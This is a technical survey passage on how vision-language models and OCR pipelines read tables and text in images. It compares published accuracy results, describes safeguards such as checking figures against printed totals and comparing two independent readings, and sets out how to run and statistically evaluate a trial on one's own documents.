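Something similar may have happened in a pipeline that Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested. They gave the language model Qwen3-235B the text of each image and asked it to find mistakes. With an accurate transcript that kept the misspellings, it reported a mistake in 59% of the faulty images. With a transcript from HunyuanOCR, a small VLM, it reported one in 15%. HunyuanOCR had probably corrected many of the misspellings or left some text out. The researchers blame recognition errors, but random misreadings should have given the language model more mistakes to report.

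### Short answers to questions in images

Sun and colleagues studied the other failure, in which a model reads the text but skips the reasoning. They gave seven VLMs the same tasks in five forms: as typed text, as an image that included the instructions, as an image with typed instructions, and with one-pass or two-pass transcription. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems in words:

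| Model | Text | Image only | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83% | 96.51% | 77.86% | 68.16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56% | 30.71% | 56.94% | 94.77% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01% | 42.53% | 73.92% | 87.87% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30% | 95.30% | 95.60% | 94.47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07% | 94.92% | 66.41% | 96.13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48% | 24.79% | 20.09% | 20.17% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79% | 8.11% | 75.89% | 55.12% |

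Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.77% of the problems correctly from its own transcripts, so it could clearly read the images. The length of its answers suggests that it scored only 30.71% when answering directly from the images because it skipped the reasoning. Its answers averaged 617 characters when the problem was typed and 32 when it was in an image. In one problem about a hiker's speed, the model worked through the steps from the typed version and correctly answered 6 miles per hour, but from the image it gave only the number 12.

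According to the paper, image input made most models' outputs 8.6 to 85 times shorter. Shorter outputs don't explain every loss, since InternVL3-8B scored 35 points lower with images even though its answers were slightly longer (142 words on average against 131). GPT-5.2, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost almost nothing. InternVL3.5-8B is the successor to InternVL3-8B, so newer training may already be reducing the problem.

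GPT-5.2 did worst when it transcribed the image first and then answered from the transcript, the two-pass method that worked best for Qwen3-VL-8B. It could evidently read the images, since it scored 96.51% when answering directly, but its accuracy fell by 28 points with two passes. The paper doesn't explain why. Anyone who tested only one of these models would have been misled about which method to use with the other.

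The wording of the instructions may have contributed to the short answers. They told models to put only the final answer between a pair of tags, which could be read as asking for the answer alone. Moving the instructions from typed text into the image raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score from 4.47% to 94.92%. Adding "Please think step-by-step" to the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 30.71% to 86.96% without additional training, so that model could reason about a problem in an image but often didn't unless asked to.

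Sun and colleagues also classified 5,245 errors. Calculation mistakes made up 16.7% of the errors with images and 11.1% of those with text, which is consistent with the models skipping steps. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared the same models on the same tests. The answer lengths and the recovery when the model spelled out its steps are stronger evidence of skipped steps.

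### Why word error rate predicted so little

In the two-pass tests, the correlation between a transcript's word error rate and the accuracy of the answers was only 0.163, so word error rate accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy (0.163² = 0.027). The correlation was positive, meaning that worse transcripts went with slightly better scores.

This doesn't show that transcription errors are harmless. Each data point was one model's result on one test, and the tests differed greatly in difficulty. One of them, GPQA, has graduate-level science questions that most of the models got wrong even with perfect text, so a good transcript could not have produced a high score. Word error rate, like character error rate, also counts errors equally whether or not they matter to the question.

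Comparing individual questions avoids the first problem. Sun and colleagues did this with images of text in a handwriting font, using two models and 50 questions from each of three tests. Word error rates ranged from 0.9% to 6.1%, and questions with more transcription errors were not significantly more likely to get wrong answers. The researchers acknowledge that 50 questions are too few to rule out an occasional misread number that changed an answer.

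### Real documents and questions about tables

The maths problems were black text on a plain white image. On pages from real scientific papers, most models did better from images than from text. On QASPER, a set of questions about such papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from text and 77.3% from images of the pages, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.3% and 70.8%. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because VLMs see many similar pages in training.

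Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 95.0% with text to 84.5% with screenshots of Wikipedia, but it was 95.5% when the image showed only the relevant passage in plain type. The screenshots sometimes cut off material or differed from the typed passage, so the lower score may have little to do with how well the model reads text in images. The test also had only 100 questions.

The main QASPER results leave out questions that depend on tables or figures. The appendix gives scores for four models with those questions included:

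| Model | Text, without table and figure questions | Images, without | Text, with them | Images, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 77.3% | 55.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.7% | 76.1% | 43.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 64.4% | 35.6% | 65.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.0% | 54.4% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

Images stayed well ahead, but their lead shrank by 3.3 to 6.5 points. One would expect it to grow, because the page images show the tables and figures themselves. The appendix doesn't separate table questions from figure questions, so this is weak evidence about tables, but it is a reason not to assume that the large gains from page images apply to them.

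### Training a model on its own reasoning

To fix the short answers, Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B solve about 7,000 GSM8K training problems from text and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. They paired each solution with an image of the same problem and trained only the model's language decoder to produce that solution from the image. The model's score from images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, and its average answer grew from 4 words to 110.

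The content of the solutions mattered surprisingly little. In a version that also trained the encoder, keeping the wrong solutions lowered the score only from 92.57% to 91.28%. The model seems to have learned mainly to write out its steps when the problem is in an image.

The gains on other tests were less clear. After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between its text and image scores on that test shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5, mainly because its text score fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. Its image score hardly changed.

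### Deciding whether perception is to blame

Sun and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with the MERIT experiments, in which a better visual encoder greatly improved answers about financial reports. Skipped reasoning can be the main cause of error in school maths problems because they have only a few sentences in large type, whereas a table can have hundreds of small cells, so misreading can be the main cause there.

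Even so, a gain from a better encoder doesn't prove that the old one failed to capture the printed text. When Sun and colleagues trained only Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder on the saved solutions, its GSM8K score from images rose from 30.71% to 85.29%, although two-pass reading had already shown that the model could read those images. Changing the encoder can evidently also change how the decoder responds to an image.

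A VLM might report that Repair's profit fell by 13 from 2023 to 2024, when it actually rose by 41. It may have missed the parentheses around the 27, or it may have read them and skipped a step in the calculation. Asking the model to copy the row and then show its calculation can help distinguish the two. If it copies (27) correctly and now gets 41, it probably read the figure correctly the first time but skipped a step.

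When a vision-language model copies a table entry wrongly, it may have misread the entry or rewritten it as something more plausible. One way to tell is to replace the entry in the image with a more common one of the same size and sharpness. If the model reads "Johnson" correctly but keeps turning "Jonson" into "Johnson", it can read the type well enough, and its language prior is the more likely cause.

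These checks can mislead because copying a row is a different task from answering a question about it. GPT-5.2 solved almost all the maths problems directly from images but did much worse after transcribing them. A faulty copy therefore doesn't prove that the model misread the cell when it first answered.

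## Combining the image with a transcript and checking the answer

A pipeline discards the image after transcription, and a VLM that answers directly leaves no transcript to check. A system can avoid both problems by keeping the image and the transcript. It can also check a reading before using it. Each safeguard requires extra processing or human work, and some introduce new errors.

### Giving the model both inputs

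The simplest safeguard is to give a VLM the transcript along with the image. If the transcript has 27 where the page shows (27), the model can use the image to correct the error.

Shen and colleagues tried this on SAP's business documents. These are the F1 scores, again averaged over the two document sets:

| Model | Image | OCR text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 71.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
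| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 74.3 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 72.8 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.6 | 68.3 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 73.2 | 71.6 |
| Pixtral Large | 63.1 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 70.1 | 71.5 |

With both inputs, five models did better than with their best single input and four did worse, and the gains and losses almost exactly cancel out. Using both mainly protects against low scores. The lowest score was 70.4 with both inputs, compared with 66.9 for OCR text alone and 50.1 for images alone. Someone who already knows which input suits a model gains little from adding the other.

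Results are also mixed when clean text replaces OCR output. Adding clean text to the image raised MERIT's average by 1.25 points. However, the FRES rule for choosing an input did better than always supplying both image and text, mainly because one of the two models tested did badly whenever the input included an image.

*Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) suggests there is more to gain in principle. On about 19% to 25% of questions about documents, models answered correctly with one input, text or image, and incorrectly with the other. If the two inputs were equally accurate, always picking the right one would add about 10 points of accuracy. A simple program that chose an input from the wording of the question gained only 2.0 to 2.7 points over always using text.

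Adding OCR text to the prompt does not always help. *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning (2026)* reports that it improved neither of two Qwen3-VL models on the competition's official measure, in a test of 528 visual questions. This was despite an instruction to treat the image as the main source. The researchers suspect that the models put too much trust in OCR text with repeated fragments and broken symbols.

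### When the image and the transcript disagree

Giving a model both the image and the transcript corrects an OCR error only if the model follows the image where the two conflict. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested which source six open VLMs of 2 to 8 billion parameters follow in *Which Source Wins?*. In one experiment, they paired an image of a maths problem with the typed text of a different problem, so the answer showed which source the model had used. In another, they paired 229 charts with written reports that supported a different answer to the same question.

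They then made one source harder to read, by blurring the image or by deleting and replacing characters in the text. To measure a model's preference, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers, adjusted for length:

preference for text = log P(text's answer) / its length − log P(image's answer) / its length

Heavily blurring the charts moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's preference 3.2 units towards the report, while heavily damaging the report moved it 1.8 units towards the chart. Damaging the chart had a larger effect than damaging the report on all six models, and this was still true when plain table images replaced the charts. The answers from GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash also showed this pattern.

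On the maths problems, five of the six models reacted more strongly to damaged text than to damaged images. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's preference moved by 2.0 units when the text was damaged and by 0.02 when the image was. So the models have no fixed preference for text or images that a designer could rely on.

These experiments don't cover silent errors, because Ghosh and colleagues made a source hard to read without making it wrong. The appearance of a neatly typed but incorrect 27 wouldn't lead a model to rely on it less. For the chart conflicts, the prompt also told the models that the sources disagreed, information a real system wouldn't have.

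Two other papers suggest that a wrong transcript could mislead a VLM even when it also sees the image. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities? (2025)* found that every VLM it tested got worse when an image and its caption disagreed, even though the prompt specified which of the two to report. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models (2026)* found that models stopped correcting a wrong number in the prompt as the number of objects in the picture rose. If the same happens with tables, a wrong transcript would do the most harm in large tables, where OCR errors are also most common. It may be safer to have the VLM read the image first, without the transcript, and then have a program compare its reading with the transcript.

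### TALENT: a transcript and a description

In *TALENT*, a small VLM writes a Markdown transcript of the table and then, in a separate pass, describes the table in ordinary sentences, including its structure and units. A language model answers from these two texts, without the image.

The researchers tested this on TableVQA-Bench with models from the Qwen2.5 family. A response counted as correct if it contained the expected answer. In this table, the VLM and the language model are the same size:

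| Text given to the language model | 3B models | 7B models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 72.93% | 75.47% |
| VLM's transcript | 71.47% | 73.60% |
| VLM's description | 68.07% | 72.27% |
| VLM's transcript and description (TALENT) | 74.73% | 80.67% |

Transcription errors lowered the score by only 1.5 points for the 3B models and 1.9 for the 7B models. Even with these errors, adding the description raised both pairs above their scores with a correct transcript.

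*TALENT* attributes the gain to language models' ability to use prose and to the fact that the description covers the whole table. One question was how much capital KeyBank needed to count as well capitalized. A VLM answering directly missed "(In millions)" in the header and gave 4,124, while TALENT gave $4,124 million.

But TALENT's prompt also included an instruction to answer in a full sentence with units, which the baseline prompts apparently lacked. In the paper's opening example, a model with a perfect transcript was marked wrong for answering "$54,800" instead of "$54,800 thousand". An instruction to include units might have produced part of the gain without any description.

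The paper doesn't test the same Qwen VLMs answering directly from the image. The nearest comparison is MiniCPM, another 3B VLM, which scored 74.20% that way. That is half a point below TALENT with 3B models, and MiniCPM takes one pass instead of three.

Increasing the size of the language model helped more than increasing the size of the VLM transcriber. With both models at 3B, the score was 74.73%. Using a 32B language model raised it to 83.73%, while using a 32B VLM instead raised it to 79.60%. With both at 32B, the score was 83.80%, so the larger VLM added only 0.07 points when the language model was already 32B.

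The researchers also wrote ReTabVQA, a set of 120 questions that need several calculation steps. Adding the description and the new instructions raised scores on these questions by 4.7 to 8.6 points, from 46.5–47.8% to 52.5–55.1%. Most of the remaining errors were in the calculations.

A description is a weak safeguard against misreading, because the same VLM writes both the description and the transcript. If it reads 14 as 74, it may well write 74 in both, and the language model has no image to check them against.

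### Correcting the transcript before use

A pipeline can also include a step that corrects the transcript. In *REVISE*, Shim, Hong and Lim (2025) trained a language model of about 1 billion parameters to do this. They added artificial errors to 30,000 samples of Wikipedia text, such as missing or swapped characters, wrong spaces between words, and newspaper-style columns read straight across. The model learned to restore the original text.

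Correction improved answers only slightly. On CORD, a set of receipts, it raised one language model's F1 score from 36.7 to 37.2 and another's from 44.8 to 45.0. On VisualMRC, a set of questions about web pages, it raised the answer score by 2.6% and 0.8%.

It helped search more. The average share of searches that found the right document rose from 25.3% to 28.7% on DUDE and from 65.8% to 66.7% on VisualMRC. The paper gives 29.75% instead of 28.7% for DUDE, which doesn't match its individual scores.

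GPT-4o mini compared the raw and corrected texts and selected the corrected one in 94 of 100 VisualMRC samples and 86 of 100 DUDE samples. Correction made the text much more readable but did not make the answers much more accurate. This is a risk for tables, because readers can notice a garbled figure but may miss a wrong one that looks plausible.

Versions of the model trained on a single type of error sometimes made search worse than no correction. Shim and colleagues attribute this to "over-correction", where the model changes text that was already right. They also list tables among the content that REVISE doesn't handle. A corrector that works only from text has little basis for changing Repair's 27 to (27), since both are plausible.

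A corrector with access to the image doesn't have this limit. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR? (2026)* describes a system that gives a VLM both the page image and Tesseract's output and asks it for a corrected text. The paper warns that systematically wrong OCR text can mislead the VLM, which is another example of the problem of conflicting inputs.

### Returning to the image for the evidence cells

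Most questions depend on only a few cells, so a system can check just those. The language model answers from the transcript and lists the cells it used. The system then crops those cells from the image, with their row labels and column headers, and a VLM reads them without access to the transcript. To check the change in Repair's profit, the VLM reads two figures, two years and one label.

Cropping also keeps the input within limits on image size. In Qwen2.5-VL, an average HiTab image takes about 3,500 visual tokens, while two full-width strips of it, each 60 pixels high, take about 490 together. One strip can hold the header and the other the row, and neither has to be shrunk to fit a limit of 1,024 tokens.

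The method works only if the pipeline keeps each cell's position on the page and the crop includes the headers. If the transcript has moved Repair's 14 into the 2023 column, checking it against a crop of the number alone will confirm the 14 but won't reveal that the column is wrong. The system also can't check a row that the transcript left out.

*Question-Guided Evidence Acquisition for Multimodal Visual Question Answering (2026)* presents Q-Guide, a system that searches in several steps for the evidence a question requires. On DocVQA2026, a document question-answering test, it scored 65.0%, while a single prompt with page images and OCR text scored 38.8%. In another test, on naming characters, replacing the OCR text with correct text raised Q-Guide's score from 32.4% to 53.7%, but the single prompt's only from 23.1% to 24.9%. Neither test was specific to tables, and Q-Guide's repeated steps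 take more model calls than a single prompt.

*Loud and Clear (2026)* kept the page images unchanged and added OCR text only for selected regions, which gave much smaller gains. Accuracy rose by 2.09 percentage points on one set of 1,623 questions (about 34 more right answers) and by 0.61 points on another set of 1,488 (about 9 more).

A pipeline can use confidence scores to help decide which cells to read again. It can also include the possible readings of an unclear cell in the transcript, for example "433 or 438". Sun and colleagues told models to write "[illegible]" for unclear words, which prevents a guess from being mistaken for a reading but also discards the guess.

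A VLM's confidence can be estimated from the probabilities of its output tokens or by asking the model how confident it is. *ViTaB-A (2026)*, which tests whether models can cite the right table cells, compares the two methods because they often disagree. Neither is likely to catch a model rewriting the table's text, because the model may confidently replace "Jonson" with "Johnson".

### Doing the arithmetic in code

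A program doesn't make addition errors, and it leaves a record that a person can check. ExpliCIT-QA, the system by Hormazábal Lagos and colleagues that answered the question about North American sales, saves the transcribed table, the reasoning steps and the Python code. A separate model then describes what the code did. This description is based on the code that ran, but it doesn't show whether the VLM read 44,517 correctly. To check that, a reviewer has to compare the saved table with the image.

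The system also has ready-made functions that accept approximate matches, so a search for "Repair" can still find a row labelled "Repalr". However, these functions could also confuse two different names, such as Riverside and Riverview.

These are its scores on TableVQA-Bench with three sizes of Qwen 3, next to the two-pass result for the GPT-4 models:

| | Wikipedia, original styling | Wikipedia, random styling | True-or-false statements | Company reports | Overall |
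|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpliCIT-QA, 4B | 35.99% | 44.97% | 2.68% | 29.76% | 27.69% |
| ExpliCIT-QA, 8B | 38.85% | 53.02% | 2.23% | 31.22% | 30.27% |
| ExpliCIT-QA, 14B | 42.99% | 49.66% | 4.91% | 29.76% | 31.50% |
| GPT-4V and GPT-4 | 45.2% | 55.6% | 78.0% | 95.2% | 60.7% |

Hormazábal Lagos and colleagues mainly blame the step that reads the table. But misread tables can't explain a score below 5% on true-or-false statements, since random guesses would get about half of them right. The programs more likely returned answers in a format that was scored as wrong. The researchers note that 44517 and $44,517 don't match exactly.

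The overall scores aren't quite comparable either. ExpliCIT-QA's percentages are consistent with a total of 892 questions, close to the benchmark's 894 images, while the GPT-4 models answered all 1,500 questions. It is therefore unclear how much, if at all, the inspectable steps reduce accuracy.

A program can also run correctly but perform the wrong calculation or use wrongly extracted cells. Wrongly extracted cells were the main cause of error in the *CoReTab* sample, so the program's inputs need to be checked. If the table has totals, the program can do part of that check itself.

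### Checking against printed totals

The printed 2023 total in the annual report is 481. If the transcript has lost the parentheses that mark Repair's 27 as negative, the column adds up to 412 + 96 + 27 = 535, which is 54 too high. Losing a minus sign changes a sum by twice the number, and half of 54 is 27, so the Repair figure is a likely source of the error.

The check also catches some structural errors. If the parser skips Repair's loss and moves the row left, all three columns fail to add up. If the Storage row is missing, the columns fall short by 96, 103 and 118, which are Storage's profits.

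*TableVision (2026)*, a study of historical tables, proves that if only one row is missing, the differences give its figures but don't identify the row. Several missing rows, or a misreading in every column, could produce the same differences, so someone still has to look at the page.

Some errors leave the total unchanged:

- Two misreadings can cancel out. If Freight becomes 442 and Storage becomes 66, the column still adds up to 481.
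- Figures can swap rows. If Freight and Storage exchange their profits, every sum is still right, but a question about either segment gets the wrong answer.
- A wrong year, a wrong row label or a missing "£ million" has no effect on the addition.
- If every figure in a column is a loss and the parser drops all the parentheses, including those around the total, the column still adds up.

Subtotals narrow these gaps. *TableVision* shows that when the subtotals are read correctly, two errors that cancel out go undetected only if both are in the same group.

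A check can fail even when the table was read correctly. Lonkar points out that the document itself may be inconsistent, and that each check has to allow for rounding and local accounting rules. If a company rounds each segment and the total separately, the sum of the segments can differ from the printed total by 1 with no misreading. A check that allows a difference of 1 would also miss a misreading of 412 as 411.

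*Reclassified to Conform (2026)* reports 5,490 checks on totals in financial statements compiled from company filings. Of these, 5,313 matched exactly, 162 were off because of rounding and 15 failed. A check with no allowance for rounding would have raised 177 alarms, most of them false. Another 2,056 checks couldn't be run, mostly because no filing specified how the figures should add up.

When a check fails, the system should read the column again or send it to a person. Asking a language model to make the numbers add up is risky because it could reach 481 by changing Storage from 96 to 42 without correcting Repair's 27.

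Figures that can't be checked against a total may appear elsewhere in the same document. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking (2025)* describes a system that finds mentions of the same figure in different tables and tests whether they agree. Repair's profits of 14 and 31, for instance, appear in both the profit table and the table of revenue and profit. The hard part is recognizing that two cells refer to the same thing when their labels differ.

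### Comparing two readings

Two systems can read the same table separately, and a program can flag every cell where they disagree. The program should count different notations for the same value, such as (27) and −27, as agreement.

Suppose each reader gets 3% of cells wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reader is wrong about a given cell is

1 − 0.97² = 5.9%

Both are wrong on only 0.09% of cells, and in those cells they usually give different wrong values, which the program also flags. In a table of 200 cells, a person would have to check about 12 and would miss almost no errors.

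If half of each reader's errors are shared and identical, both readers give the same wrong value for 1.5% of cells, and the program misses these errors. Each reader is wrong alone for another 1.5%, so the program flags 3%. In the same table, that is six cells to check and three undetected errors. These readers look better because they disagree half as often, but the program misses half of each one's errors.

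The more cells a calculation uses, the more likely it is to include a missed error. If the errors are spread evenly, the survival formula gives a 17% chance (1 − 0.985^12) that a sum of twelve cells contains at least one undetected error.

A printed total can sometimes settle a disagreement between readers. Say one reader has 412 for Freight and 27 for Repair, while the other has 472 and (27). Of the four possible combinations, only 412 with (27) makes the column add up to the printed 481, so the program can recover the correct column even though each reader got one value wrong. *TableVision* proves that this works only if no two combinations have the same sum; otherwise, a person has to decide.

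In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of using a second VLM to check transcripts, on 1,000 PDF pages whose transcripts people had graded. The second VLM either judged the transcript against the image or wrote its own, which a program compared with the first. Comparison identified transcript quality better, with F1 scores of 48 to 51, against 36 to 40 for judging. On the worst transcripts, comparison scored 65 to 70, against 48 to 55. On the best ones, judging did better with two of the three VLMs. A second transcript is therefore more useful for finding bad transcripts than for confirming good ones.

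They also combined the outputs of several VLMs and sent the 7.3% of images on which the VLMs disagreed most to a stronger model. On OCRBench, a text-reading test, this scored 907 out of 1,000, compared with 902 without the stronger model and 888 for the best single model. Most of the gain came from combining the VLMs, which requires running several of them on every image.

### Which readers make the same mistakes

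Zhang and colleagues base their method on the observation that correct readings agree while wrong ones differ. But wrong readings can also agree when VLMs rewrite the text. Two VLMs trained on similar text can both turn "Jonson" into "Johnson", and the program will count that as agreement. VLMs can also share parts, such as the visual encoder that MinerU2.5's developers took from Qwen2-VL.

The evidence for shared errors comes from other tasks. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 VLMs from eight families on questions about photographs. The question-by-question correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for every model, and the correlation doesn't show that models gave the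 same wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies. A misread cell has many more possible wrong values than a multiple-choice question, so the rate for tables could be much lower. Still, using VLMs from two different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

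Conventional OCR engines tend to fail for different reasons than VLMs. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) tested both on 60 ultrasound reports and found that Tesseract's errors increased with blur and shadow, while the VLMs' errors hardly did. But Karamolegkou and colleagues found that VLMs reading Greek and Arabic editions got stuck repeating text or switched to the wrong script, which the traditional systems didn't do. Similarly, in tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-235B restored shuffled words and Tesseract didn't.

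None of these studies counts how often a VLM and an OCR engine give the same wrong value for a table cell. The two can share errors, for example when a speck of dirt makes a 3 look like an 8. GLM-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL are themselves VLMs, despite the "OCR" in their names, so pairing either with another VLM may add little independence.

A conventional OCR engine may also make more errors, leaving more cells to check. If a VLM gets 3% of cells wrong and an OCR engine independently gets 10% wrong, they will disagree on about 25 cells in a table of 200, and on average both will be wrong on fewer than one cell. Comparing the two VLMs that have half their errors in common would flag only six cells but miss three errors.

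## Choosing a system by a trial on one's own tables

Published comparisons disagree because they use different models, documents and questions, so they can only narrow the choice. A trial on a few hundred questions about one's own tables can often settle it, or at least show that the candidates are too close to separate. The trial's rules should be set before any results come in, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the scoring rule that favours a system one already likes.

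### Sampling the tables

It is better to group the tables by size, layout and image quality and draw some from each group, because a purely random sample may contain very few difficult tables. Three sizes, two layouts (simple or with merged headers) and two levels of image quality make 12 groups, so 200 tables give 16 or 17 per group.

For *ParseBench*, a test of document parsers, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) also sampled by difficulty and limited how much came from any one source. But 54.5% of the table pages are from one collection of insurance filings, so the results are a weak guide to, say, hospital records.

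Equal groups rarely match the real workload, so the final score has to be an average weighted by each group's share of that workload. For example, half the sample might be photographs when they are only 10% of the actual work. If a VLM gets 95% right on clean pages and 70% on photographs, while a pipeline gets 93% and 80%, the pipeline has the higher unweighted score, 86.5% to 82.5%. Weighted by the actual work, the VLM would score higher, 92.5% to 91.7%.

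Some tables should be set aside for adjusting prompts and settings, and the rest used for testing. Tables from the same supplier or report tend to look alike, so they should all go into the same group. Otherwise, the trial partly tests the systems on near copies of tables they were tuned on.

### Writing the questions

The trial questions should resemble the ones people will ask, with enough lookups, comparisons, counts and sums to show where each system fails. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful template of 17 question types in five groups: reading cells, calculating, checking claims, working out what-if cases and using colour. It has 928 questions about 402 screenshots, scans and photographs from the web.

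Questions that require reading many cells are much harder. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, answered 83.7% of one-cell questions correctly but only 57.3% of those that needed more than 30 cells. Models also found cells near the top left more reliably than cells deep in the table, so a trial with questions only about the first few rows will be too easy.

A few questions should have no answer in the table, to test whether a system reports that the answer is missing. *RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes blank fields that a system has to report as empty. Its 1,356 questions about mortgage, financial, shipping and medical documents identify a cell by its labels, not its position, and specify the format of the answer. Two models drafted the answers, and a person checked every one against the page. Joshi, Kim and colleagues kept some of the questions on which the models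 disagreed, because dropping them all would have removed many of the hardest.

Scoring should ignore harmless differences in format. The *RealDocBench* scorer treats "$1,234" and 1234 as equal, which is sensible for most lookups but too lenient when the currency is part of the answer.

### Preparing the transcripts and running the systems

Someone should prepare reference transcripts for perhaps 50 of the 200 tables, chosen at random in advance. Substituting these for the OCR output then measures the loss from transcription. A VLM can write the first drafts for a person to correct, but it shouldn't be one of the candidates, since any error the person overlooks would then count in that candidate's favour.

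The trial then runs the same questions through three systems: a pipeline, a VLM given only the image, and a combination, such as the VLM given both image and transcript. Using the same answering model in all three makes the results easier to interpret. Each system should get the same amount of prompt tuning on the tables set aside earlier. Joshi and colleagues used one fixed setup for every system and acknowledged that tuning would probably have raised some scores.

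If the budget allows, each system should answer every question several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, where averaging ten answers to each question instead of using one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

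### Finding the cause of each wrong answer

Some apparent errors come from the tester's scoring or answer key. Jiang and colleagues first excluded correct answers in an unexpected format and questions with doubtful answer keys, then assigned each remaining wrong answer one main cause.

For a pipeline, comparing the evidence cells in the transcript with the page usually reveals the cause. Suppose the question is how much Repair's profit changed from 2023 to 2024, and the right answer is a rise of 41:

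- A fall of 13, with 27 in the transcript where the page has (27), is a reading error.
- A rise of 17, with Repair's figures one column too far left, is a placing error.
- A fall of 41, with a correct transcript, is a reasoning error.

If an answer has more than one fault, it makes sense to count only the earliest, because fixing a later step alone wouldn't have made the answer correct.

When a VLM answers from the image, the tester can prompt it to list, in the same response as its answer, the row, column and value of each cell it uses. This list is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a copy of the table made afterwards, though it isn't proof.

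Two people should label some of the errors separately to see whether they understand the categories the same way. *TableVista* showed that one researcher can call a mistake a reading error while another calls the same mistake a failure of spatial alignment.

The error counts show what to improve. Sharper images or a better OCR engine can reduce reading errors, and better table structure recognition can reduce placing errors. For reasoning errors, the options are a stronger answering model or doing the arithmetic in code. Published breakdowns are a poor substitute for these counts because the main cause of error differs between studies. Huang and colleagues found that locating and reading cells caused most errors in nearly all the models they tested, whereas reasoning was the largest cause for the model Jiang and colleagues tested.

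### When to decline or ask a person

A system can decline to answer when it can't find the table or the requested row. It should pass a case to a person when a total doesn't add up, two readings disagree, or a cell the answer depends on is illegible.

For other cases, the choice depends on the cost of a mistake. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace this approach to Chow (1970), who weighed the cost of an error against the cost of declining. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, C the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and R the cost of a review that always finds the right one. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so a system should accept only if

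p > 1 − R/C

If a review costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $50, skipping the review makes sense only if the answer is at least 96% likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs $6, the threshold falls to about 67%.

Estimating p is the hard part. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested this at the bank OCBC with two VLMs that extracted fields from invoices and advertising orders. They wanted to approve fields automatically while keeping errors among the approved fields at or below 10%. Using the VLMs' stated confidence, they could approve only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields. Repeating each question five times and counting how often the answers matched worked no better, because the VLM often repeated the same wrong value.

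They then combined several signals: how legible the text was, whether OCR agreed, whether the value was where it usually appears on similar pages, whether it passed arithmetic and other checks, and whether a second VLM agreed. This let them approve 49% to 72% of fields. An error rate of 10% would still be far too high for most accounts. The method also relies heavily on similar past pages, so it will probably help less with one-off tables than with standard invoices.

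Anyone who uses such a cutoff should set it on the tables held back for tuning and check it on the others. Lonkar points out that the true error rate can be above zero even when the check finds no errors. With no errors in 100 accepted answers, the true rate could still be about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free answers.

Human review also takes time. If a company receives 5,000 questions a day and sends a fifth of them to reviewers, who spend two minutes on each, the reviews take about 33 hours of staff time a day. Lonkar also recommends recording how often reviewers accept a wrong answer or change a right one.

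### Comparing two systems on 400 questions

Suppose the VLM and the pipeline each answered the same 400 questions once:

| | Pipeline right | Pipeline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VLM right | 300 | 38 |
| VLM wrong | 22 | 40 |

The VLM got 338 right (84.5%) and the pipeline 322 (80.5%), a difference of 16 questions, or 4 points. Only the 60 questions on which one system was right and the other wrong contribute to that difference. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary between samples of questions, is

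√(38 + 22 − 16²/400) / 400 = 1.93 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Miller recommends this paired calculation because the same questions tend to be hard for different systems. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would give a wider interval, from −1.3 to 9.3 points.

The interval only just excludes zero, and a significance test can come out either way. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard one for such data. It gives

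(38 − 22)² / (38 + 22) = 4.27

If the systems were equally accurate, a value this high would occur about 3.9% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit. But *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies a correction for small counts that raises this probability to 5.3%. An exact calculation gives 5.2%.

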